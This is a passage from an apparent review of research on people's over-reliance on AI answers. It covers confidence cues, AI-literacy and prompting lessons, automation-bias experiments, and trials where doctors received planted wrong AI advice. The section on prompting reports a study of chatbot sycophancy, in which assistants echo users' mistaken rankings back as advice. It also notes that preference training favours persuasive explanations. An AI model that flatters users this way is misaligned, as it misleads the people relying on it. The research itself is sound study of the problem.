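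Among people who saw a confidence cue, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. Right answers were also rated 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. Confidence and correctness therefore had similarly small effects on ratings. The wrong physics answer multiplied two numbers instead of dividing them, and the wrong plant advice was to water a desert-hardy snake plant every day. People rated such answers as fairly accurate even when the chatbot expressed low confidence.

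The choice of cue mattered little. Plain labels and sources produced slightly more trust than percentages, and no two cues clearly differed in how accurate people thought the answer was. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of cue no longer made a clear difference to their trust. However, trust in the chatbot fell more after a confident wrong answer than after a doubtful one. Participants gave opinions of a screenshot and didn't have to decide whether to act on the answer, so the experiment can't give an over-reliance rate.

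### Costs in time and satisfaction

The main drawback of these remedies is the time they take. In the tutoring study, both kinds of explanation nearly doubled the time per task compared with a verdict alone, and neither clearly improved accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment, participants spent 2.1 minutes on an answer when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

Whether adding sources is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. In that experiment, adding sources to a bare answer made people take about 11 seconds longer when the answer was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, sources would add about 22 minutes per hundred answers, but people would accept one fewer wrong answer and between five and six more right ones. That could be worth the extra time for a question about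 a prescription, but not for a trivia question.

Users who are more satisfied with an answer are often less cautious about it. When Theta gave a right answer, 71% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if the answer came alone, 28% if it came with an explanation, and 13% if it came with an explanation and sources. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss and Schmitt, 2026), 128 people viewed charts of how AI systems had reached decisions, with and without a language model's written explanation. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. These ratings don't measure whether people understood the charts better or trusted the right decisions.

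Kim and colleagues point out that developers often train language models on human preferences, and that people prefer longer, more detailed answers. Such training would tend to produce models that give persuasive explanations by default. Expressions of doubt in the first person improved accuracy but made people less willing to use the system, so a company that judged both features by user satisfaction would probably keep the explanations and remove the doubt.

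Checking may take less effort if software also helps people decide what to check. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, built a tool that picks out the doubtful parts of a long answer, ranks them, explains the concern about each and suggests what to do about it. They tested it on 18 people who had limited time to verify an answer before handing it on. Compared with an ordinary confidence cue, the tool helped people verify more efficiently, direct their effort better and feel less burdened. With so few participants, the size of these benefits is uncertain. The tool can also direct people to an error only if it has flagged that part of the answer.

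## Trials of user training

People receive warnings, explanations and confidence cues while they are using an AI system. Training comes earlier, so its effect has to last until they encounter a wrong answer, perhaps weeks later and in a different task. Some researchers have taught people facts about AI, such as how language models produce text and where they fail. Others have had people practise asking questions and checking the answers. Psychologists who study industrial control systems have let trainees experience a failure before they had to depend on the system.

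Teaching users facts about AI may give them a reason to doubt an answer, but it does not help them much in finding the error. Practice may make them better at checking, and seeing the AI fail may persuade them that checking is worth the effort.

### Facts about AI

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short text on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. All read a brief introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. A randomly chosen 19 also read about how ChatGPT predicts the next word, how to write a good prompt, what mistakes it makes and how to check its answers, with screenshots of real mistakes. This group read for 4.3 minutes on average, and the others for 0.9 minutes.

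The students then attempted eight competition puzzles meant for seventh and eighth graders. Each puzzle appeared beside a screenshot of GPT-4o's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for four. Students could use the solution or choose one of four other answers.

| | Introduction only | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right answers | 19.1% | 36.8% |
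| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Response criterion (c) | −0.51 | −0.15 |

A trial of 36 students is too small to support the claim in the paper's title. The seven-point fall in over-reliance could be due to chance, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. Halving over-reliance would fall just outside that range. The researchers would have needed about 260 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real seven-point fall. The rise in rejected right answers is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.025), but its size is also uncertain and could be anywhere from two to 33 points.

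The simplest explanation is still that the lesson made students distrust ChatGPT in general. Puppart and Aru doubt this because general distrust should also have reduced over-reliance. But over-reliance did fall somewhat in their sample, and their data are consistent with a true fall as large as the rise in under-reliance. The apparent drop in sensitivity may be just noise.

If these rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, the lesson would do more harm than good. For every 100 answers, students would reject 16 more right ones, while the number of wrong ones they accepted would fall by less than one.

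The students rejected 69 of the wrong solutions but then chose the right answer only 22 times (32%), little better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Most of them had apparently become suspicious of ChatGPT's solution without being able to solve the puzzle themselves.

The lesson had little chance to improve students' checking. It advised them to ask the same question several times in different words and to ask for step-by-step reasoning, but they were looking at a fixed screenshot and could do neither. They also took no longer to decide than the other group. Puppart and Aru note that students who took longer accepted fewer wrong answers, and they link over-reliance to fast thinking. But the slower students also rejected more of the right answers, so taking longer was associated with rejecting answers whether they were right or wrong.

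The students who read the full lesson said they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not clearly more about its limitations, perhaps because they already knew about them. A lesson is unlikely to reduce over-reliance by telling people what they already know but do not act on, as the students in Skitka's cockpit experiment also showed.

Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. The participants were mostly university students, and the AI was simulated. Puppart and Aru also cite research linking greater knowledge of AI to less over-reliance. In one survey-based comparison, clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who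 were "extremely familiar" with it. Such familiarity usually comes from years of study or work, and people who have it also differ from others in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a short lesson can do.

### Teaching where an AI tends to fail

Some older studies taught people which cases to doubt. In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chiang and Yin gave people a short text explaining that a model can perform worse on data unlike the data it learned from. For example, a system trained on scans from one hospital may make more mistakes on scans from another. Puppart and Aru report that this text significantly reduced over-reliance. Its advantage over a general lesson about AI is that users who can recognise an unfamiliar kind of case know when to be careful.

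*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) continued this research with lessons about machine learning. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) applied a similar idea to language models. People were taught the patterns in a model's failures and then asked to predict which questions it would get wrong. Their predictions improved for questions from ten subjects and got worse for four.

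Predicting errors is a useful test because it separates what people have learned about the AI from how well they can do the task themselves, but it does not show whether they would reject the errors. The four subjects that went badly also suggest a risk in such lessons. Someone who applies a pattern beyond the group of questions it describes will expect failures where the model is reliable.

Knowing how a model works is less directly useful. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people did a role-play called LLMimic, in which they went through a language model's training as if they were the model. They rated their AI literacy at 55.2 points, compared with 51.4 among 133 people who had a different lesson. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, 0.43 points after the role-play and 0.37 after the other lesson. Both lessons discussed the limitations of AI, which may have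 lowered trust. If so, the role-play taught people something about models without making them much warier than a plain account of the limitations did.

A trial about health questions found the most selective effect of a factual lesson. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025) tested a short animation and a set of images designed with members of the public. Both explained what ChatGPT is and which health questions are riskier to ask it. The participants were 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. A randomly chosen control group answered the same questions without seeing either lesson.

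| | No lesson | Images | Animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 3.90 | 3.94 |
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 2.69 | 2.42 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0 to 5) | 3.14 | 3.7 | 4.13 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 2.84 | 2.58 |

The lower-risk questions included learning about an illness and simplifying reliable information. The higher-risk ones included interpreting a blood test and deciding whether symptoms called for a doctor. People who saw either lesson trusted ChatGPT less overall and became less willing to ask it the higher-risk questions, but they were no less willing to ask the lower-risk ones. A lesson that only made people suspicious would have made them less willing to ask both kinds.

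Ayre and colleagues measured what people intended to do, though, and acknowledge that a change in intention may not change behaviour. Participants rated example questions just after learning which kinds were risky, so some may have given the answer that the lesson called for. Someone who wakes at night with chest pain and has a chatbot at hand may act differently.

The trial also concerns whether users ask a chatbot a question, while most of these studies concern the later decision of whether to accept its answer. A user who doesn't ask a risky question avoids a wrong answer but also misses any right answer the chatbot would have given. Users who do ask still have to judge the reply, and the trial did not test whether the lessons helped with that.

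### Practice in prompting

Lessons on using AI often teach people to write better prompts. This can improve the answers they get, but it does not necessarily help them notice when an answer is wrong.

An experiment with management consultants suggests that training might even do harm. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 people at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an overview of prompting. Some worked on creative product tasks that suited GPT-4. Others worked on a business case that the researchers had designed to be too hard for GPT-4, because it required combining a spreadsheet with information from interviews.

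On the product tasks, AI made the consultants faster and improved their work. On the business case, 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with only GPT-4 and 60.0% of those who also received the overview, according to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). Across the two AI groups, the share of correct answers was on average 19 percentage points lower than without AI.

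AI clearly did harm on this case, but it is not clear that the overview did further harm. If the consultants were spread evenly across the six combinations of task and condition, each group had about 126 people, and a gap of 10.6 points between two groups of that size could be due to chance (p of about 0.08). Further harm is still plausible, because the overview taught consultants how to prompt GPT-4 but not how to check its output, and people who have just learned how to get good results from a tool may use it more or expect more of it.

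The researchers released these results as a working paper in September 2023, and the journal *Organization Science* published them in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026). MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* concludes that working near the limits of an AI's ability takes skill and training. The experiment supports that conclusion only if the training covers those limits. The experiment measured right answers, so it does not show how many of the consultants' mistakes came from accepting GPT-4's answer.

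Chatbots tend towards sycophancy, so a user who reveals a mistaken opinion may get it back as advice. Better prompting can prevent this. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. Participants did this before and after a lesson on prompting that was either general or about sycophancy.

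After the lesson, the assistant copied participants' wrong rankings less often and gave better advice, but participants' mistakes still affected the advice in other ways. Everyone received some form of training, so part of the improvement may have come from having done a similar task before. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that prompting skills and AI literacy may not be enough to stop users' errors from affecting an assistant's advice, and that the systems themselves have to change.

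This kind of training reduces the number of wrong outputs a person receives, but it could leave them just as ready to accept those that remain.

### Practice in judging answers

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, went further by having pupils practise the whole exchange. In a two-hour workshop at a French middle school, pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer may be wrong. They then worked in small groups on exercises that each gave them a goal and a prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked a further question if needed.

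Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended the workshop used a chatbot to do six science exercises, which the workshop had not covered. Each exercise came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information, so the chatbot would probably give a vague or incomplete answer. The pupils did not know this, and could use the suggested prompt or write their own.

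| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted poor prompts | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted good prompts | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a further question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Sensitivity to the quality of prompts (d′) | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Final score (out of 20) | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The workshop group accepted fewer of the poor prompts and about as many of the good ones. Researchers hope for this pattern, but the difference in sensitivity could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The clearest change was that further questions more than doubled. A pupil who asks a further question has noticed that something is missing and is trying to fix it, without having to reject the chatbot's help altogether.

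Two of the three main measures, accepting prompts and asking further questions, do not show whether pupils believed false answers. A pupil can reject a poor prompt, write a better one and then believe a mistake in the reply. The third, pupils' judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct, comes closer to measuring over-reliance. The workshop group's judgements depended more on whether the prompt had been good, which suggests that these pupils were better at recognising inadequate answers. But the comparison covers only exercises in which pupils had accepted the suggested prompt, and the workshop had changed which pupils did that.

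Pupils without the workshop scored 4.3 points lower on average when they replaced a good prompt than when they used it, presumably because their own versions left out something important. Workshop pupils scored 1.6 points higher on average when they replaced a good prompt. Practice may therefore add to scepticism by helping pupils write a better prompt when they reject a good one. The exact figures are uncertain because pupils chose which prompts to replace and rejected only a minority of the good ones.

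Clerc and colleagues could not assign individual pupils at random. The timetable determined which whole classes went to the workshop, and one class may have been better at science than another. The main analyses treat pupils as independent of their classmates, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are. Of the 162 pupils who took part, the researchers excluded 27 who attended the workshop but missed the exercises and another 19 who did not finish, leaving 76 in the workshop group and 40 in the other. If the absent pupils were less interested in school than the rest, the workshop group would look somewhat better than it should.

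### The TRACE trial in Chongqing

A larger trial, *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026), tested practice over several weeks. It was registered with the American Economic Association's registry of randomised trials and enrolled 480 second-year students in 24 classes at three vocational colleges in Chongqing, China. Within each group of four classes taught by the same teacher, a computer assigned one class to each of four conditions: access to an AI model, a decision procedure called TRACE, both, or neither.

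TRACE has five steps. The student states the decision, reviews the evidence and its uncertainty, compares alternatives and their consequences, sets out criteria and trade-offs, and acts, updating the decision if something changes. Students practised on career decisions in four weekly lessons of 45 minutes. They started with full written prompts and got gradually fewer, until only a brief cue remained. Fading the prompts should make students carry out the steps themselves, so that they can continue without help.

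The trial could answer both questions that the Estonian and French studies leave open. After TRACE support ended, students trained with AI received ten fixed pieces of AI advice. Some were correct, and others contained a factual error, ignored a constraint, did not fit the person's values or lacked necessary information. Students got credit for a piece of advice only if they handled it properly, reached a suitable judgement and explained it adequately. Xiong also recorded how often students corrected a wrong judgement after seeing the advice and how often they abandoned a right one. To test whether the skill lasted, Xiong had students do similar tasks without AI or TRACE five days after a supported assessment, and again later.

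The trial ended in August 2026, but Xiong has posted no results for any of these outcomes, so it is still unknown whether TRACE improved students' use of AI advice or whether any improvement lasted after support was withdrawn.

Some features of the trial will affect how far its results can be trusted when they appear. Xiong registered the trial on 30 August 2026, after it was over, so no earlier public record shows which outcomes were the main ones. An internal plan named two main outcomes, and Xiong fixed the answer key before recruiting students. The comparison of AI advice involves only 12 classes, a small number for a trial that assigned whole classes. Fewer students took the ten-item test in the AI-only classes (103 of 120) than in the classes that also had TRACE (114 of 120). If weaker students were more likely to miss it, the AI-only group would look better than it was, and the benefit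 of TRACE would look smaller.

### Letting trainees meet failures

Operators of automated equipment are often told that it can fail but never see it fail during training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared telling trainees about failures with letting them experience failures. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid at any time by opening the instrument readings.

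All the students were told that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. In training, the aid worked perfectly for half of them. It missed two of ten faults for the other half, and the experimenter told this group afterwards how well they had detected faults. All the students then worked for 100 minutes with an aid that missed two faults and gave one wrong diagnosis at the end.

| | Only told about failures | Had met missed faults |
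|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |

The groups had only about ten people each, but the difference at the first missed fault is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Students who had already encountered missed faults also looked at the readings more often while everything seemed normal. Telling the other students to cross-check had not been enough.

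By the second missed fault, the groups were almost equal, because the students in the other group had now had the same experience during the test. This kind of training therefore teaches people earlier what they would learn anyway from the first failure they notice. It is very useful where the first failure could be a disaster, but less so where people soon notice failures and these do little harm.

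In total, 74% of students ordered the wrong repair after the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and those who had seen it miss faults in training did so about as often as the others. They had learned to distrust the aid when it reported no fault, but not when it diagnosed one. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which wrong diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but not watch the readings more closely when the aid reported no fault.

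In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used a newer version of the simulation to test how long the effect of one failure lasts. Their 88 engineering students learned to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test to take part. They then worked with an aid that gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. Half of the students had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start.

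Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure (20.4%) accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). The size of the reduction is uncertain because so few students made the error, but a difference in how students checked the diagnoses also suggests that seeing a failure helped. In the two groups with the longer run, students who had seen a failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to check each diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others.

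A single failure sharply reduced students' trust in the aid, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking stayed nearly complete even after their trust returned, so the experience seems to have left them with a habit of checking that did not depend on suspicion.

Checking did not always help. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the relevant readings. The other five had opened all of them, but four of these students could not correctly recall what the readings had shown. Training that gets people to open the evidence may still not get them to take it in.

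In the same year, Manzey and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This fits the experiments if "prevented" means eliminated, since even students who had encountered failures made some errors. The conclusion would be too pessimistic if it meant that training has no effect.

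These experiments did not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so they do not measure sensitivity directly. But students who had experienced a failure checked more, and because the readings could show whether a diagnosis was right, this should have helped them tell right diagnoses from wrong ones. Where people have nothing to check against, experiencing failures may only make them use the system less.

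An experiment with generative AI shows this second possibility. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI that failed on 10%, 30% or 50% of its attempts. People who saw more errors used the AI less. Errors on easy diagrams had no clearly different effect from errors on hard ones, although failing at something easy might seem a worse sign of the AI's reliability. Trainers often show people absurd mistakes on simple problems, as the Estonian lesson did. This result gives some reason to doubt that such examples teach more than ordinary errors would.

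### How long the effects last

Most of these researchers tested people soon after training them.

| | Training | When tested |
|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Text, about four minutes | Same session |
| Ayre and colleagues | Short animation or images | Same session |
| Bahner and colleagues | Two missed faults in an hour's practice | Same session |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | One wrong diagnosis | 30 minutes to two hours later |
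| Clerc and colleagues | Two-hour workshop | Two days later |
| Xiong | Four 45-minute lessons | Five days after an assessment, and again later (no results yet) |

The longest gap with published results is thus two days, but schools and employers who buy training want it to work for months. The persistence that Reichenbach and colleagues found is encouraging, but it covers only 20 correct diagnoses, and a busy chatbot user might see that many right answers in a day. The students were also paid to supervise the system for a fixed time, whereas someone at work saves time by skipping a check and usually faces no consequences. Having users experience the system's failures repeatedly might keep them checking, but none of these experiments tried it.

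Longer training alone may not help if people then work for months without finding out which answers were wrong. Participants in the spacecraft simulation could easily tell when a repair was wrong because the alarm stayed on. The experiments with persuasive advisers showed that, without feedback, people can deal with an unreliable source several times and learn nothing about it. The next section covers a trial with physicians who had already received AI training.

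### Whether training transfers

Bahner and colleagues see no fault in their students distrusting only the function that had failed. Trusting each function according to its own record is more sensible than trusting or distrusting the whole system. The researchers recommend that trainees experience failures of every system function.

That is feasible for an aid with an alarm and a diagnosis, but a chatbot has no such short list of functions. Someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a court case may check every later citation and still accept its arithmetic or its summary of a contract. To cover all of its failures, a trainer would need to know them all, and they vary by subject. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) makes the related point about feedback that a model's performance on one dataset can be a poor guide to its performance on another kind of data.

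Practice in a general procedure may transfer more widely. The French pupils had practised on other subjects and still asked more questions about science two days later. Pupils can decide what a good answer must contain, and then ask for what is missing, in any subject. This works best when answers are visibly incomplete, as most in the experiment were, because pupils have no gap to notice in an answer that is complete and fluent but false.

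Users can easily apply facts about AI to new tasks, but those facts go out of date. Ayre and colleagues wrote their lessons between November 2023 and May 2024, and they note that ChatGPT has since begun to draw on real sources, which removes some of the limitations they taught. The Estonian students read that ChatGPT may fail even at simple logic and mathematics. Current models would solve most of the puzzles in that experiment, so a student who remembers the lesson today would mostly doubt correct answers.

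## Studies of doctors working through simulated cases

People who have learned to check AI outputs still need to know enough about the subject to recognise an error. Doctors often know enough, at least within their own specialty, whereas the medical students in Kıyak's and Teng's trials were still learning. Studies of doctors are therefore a good way to test whether expertise protects people from wrong AI advice.

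Expertise might help doctors see which AI suggestions are wrong, or it might just make them more resistant to all advice, good or bad. Researchers usually study this with written cases or stored scans so that no patient is harmed.

### Readers with more and less experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggested rating was right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

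The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the higher figures do not measure how well they read mammograms alone. The 60-point gap among the least experienced therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper contrast among 20 radiology residents. The residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports and recommended the next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening a year later. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and the study randomly assigned each resident a right or wrong estimate for each case. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast-imaging rotation.

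| | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Sensitivity (d′), at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: least experienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Dratsch and colleagues: most experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% | 0.6 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% | 2.6 |

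The sensitivities in the table are calculated as if every mistake under wrong advice came from accepting it. Doctors probably made some of these mistakes on their own, so the true values should be higher.

In both experiments, the more experienced doctors rejected more of the wrong advice but no more of the right advice, which suggests better judgement rather than general caution. However, a doctor who knew the answer and ignored the AI would produce the same figures. The advanced residents did at least assess the AI's estimates. Their median confidence in an estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 among the early-stage residents.

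Wrong estimates were especially dangerous when they made a cancer look harmless. In these cases, early-stage residents recommended the right next step 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was right.

Unlike these two experiments, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compares readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. Of the scans on which the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

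An even smaller study gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians assessed children's records for signs of autism. When the software's suggestion was wrong, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right two-thirds of the time. The published percentages imply that there were only four such decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians. The trained clinicians were also right less often than the trainees when the software was right (56.3% compared with 68.8%), so they may simply have paid less attention to it.

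Professional readers of medical images can also miss a problem because the AI did not flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71% without AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the readers saw far more of them than they would at work.

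Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by similar amounts whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Doctors who reject good advice

Dermatologists in a German study hardly relied on AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice was right for 19 of the 24 lesions, and the dermatologists knew that the AI was about 80% accurate. They kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice 85.6% of the time, but switched from a wrong first answer to correct advice only 10.0% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, whereas accepting every recommendation would have given them 79%.

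They resisted advice largely regardless of whether it was right. They gave up 14.4% of their right answers after wrong advice and 10.0% of their wrong answers after right advice. Measured by weight of advice, they moved only very slightly further towards right advice than wrong advice. The two-stage design may have encouraged them to keep their first answers. Küper and colleagues also counted an answer as changed only if it crossed a cut-off on a 100-point scale, so these percentages exclude smaller movements towards the advice.

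Dermatologists with more years of experience relied less on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Yet without the AI, those with more than five years of experience were barely more accurate than the others (64.1% compared with 63.5%). The advanced radiology residents, by contrast, were better at their task, which probably explains why they could resist wrong advice and still benefit from right advice.

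In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), general practitioners also diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing AI advice. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell by 24 percentage points, compared with about seven among the dermatologists. When it was right, their accuracy rose by 13 to 17 points, compared with only three among the dermatologists. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different images and presented the advice differently, but it suggests that the dermatologists were less open to advice, whether it was right or wrong.

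People who reject an AI's answer may also fail to find a better one. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images. When professors of ear medicine disagreed with the AI, they accepted its diagnosis 65.8% of the time, compared with about 80% for junior residents and 84% for senior residents. But when the professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, they reached the right one in only 11 of 26 cases. Across all ranks, clinicians who accepted the AI's diagnosis over their own were right 95.9% of the time.

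The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) argues that experienced clinicians, as a group, may have good reason to trust AI less because they have less to gain from its help. But it notes that individual clinicians often can't tell which recommendations deserve their trust.

Doctors can also get little benefit from a model that outperforms them. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the researchers did not test either explanation.

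### Explanations of biased predictions

An explanation might show doctors when to trust an AI's prediction. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with systematically biased models, whose mistakes follow a pattern instead of occurring at random. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked in hospitals in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not. Each participant judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which could be due to pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

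Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the harm. If these effects held in practice, clinicians would need to receive standard predictions in more than about 72% of cases for the benefits to outweigh the harm.

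The explanations were image-based. An image can show which part of a scan influenced a prediction, but the clinician still has to judge whether that part supports the diagnosis.

In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 American radiologists each reviewed 20 real cases with output from a language model. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Written reasoning may be easier to check because radiologists can compare each step with the scan, whereas a list may make the advice seem more plausible without giving them much to check.

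### Doctors with AI literacy training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

In the summer of 2025, the doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical references. Half the doctors, chosen at random, were given GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

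The doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the second group's cases contained none. If the two groups did equally well on the error-free cases, the second group got the diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with errors, 29 percentage points below the first group. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those doctors, their accuracy fell by about 41 percentage points.

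Part of this gap may exist because good advice helped the comparison group. No group worked without AI, so it is unclear how well the doctors would have done on their own.

The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but it can't tell us how much the training helped because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained comparison group. Untrained doctors might have followed many more of the errors, or about as many. To measure the course's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take it or not, then show both groups the same errors.

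### A traffic light from other models

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which tested a remedy on 72 doctors. All had AI training, at least ten hours of it according to DecenTrialz, a directory of clinical trials. They assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors.

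A randomly chosen group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to give doctors a realistic idea of its general reliability. The second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues probably helped, but the benefit could be anything from slight to large.

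The trial's abstract gives only an average over all six cases, so it is unclear whether the gain came on the three with errors. If all of it did, doctors with the cues scored about 15 points higher on those three. But the same average could also have arisen if green lights encouraged doctors to accept right recommendations they would otherwise have rejected. Or the cues may have led doctors to reject some right recommendations but catch enough errors to more than make up for it.

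The trial also cannot separate the effects of the two cues, because the doctors saw both or neither. Any improvement in sensitivity more likely came from the rating than from the benchmark figure, because only the rating varied from case to case.

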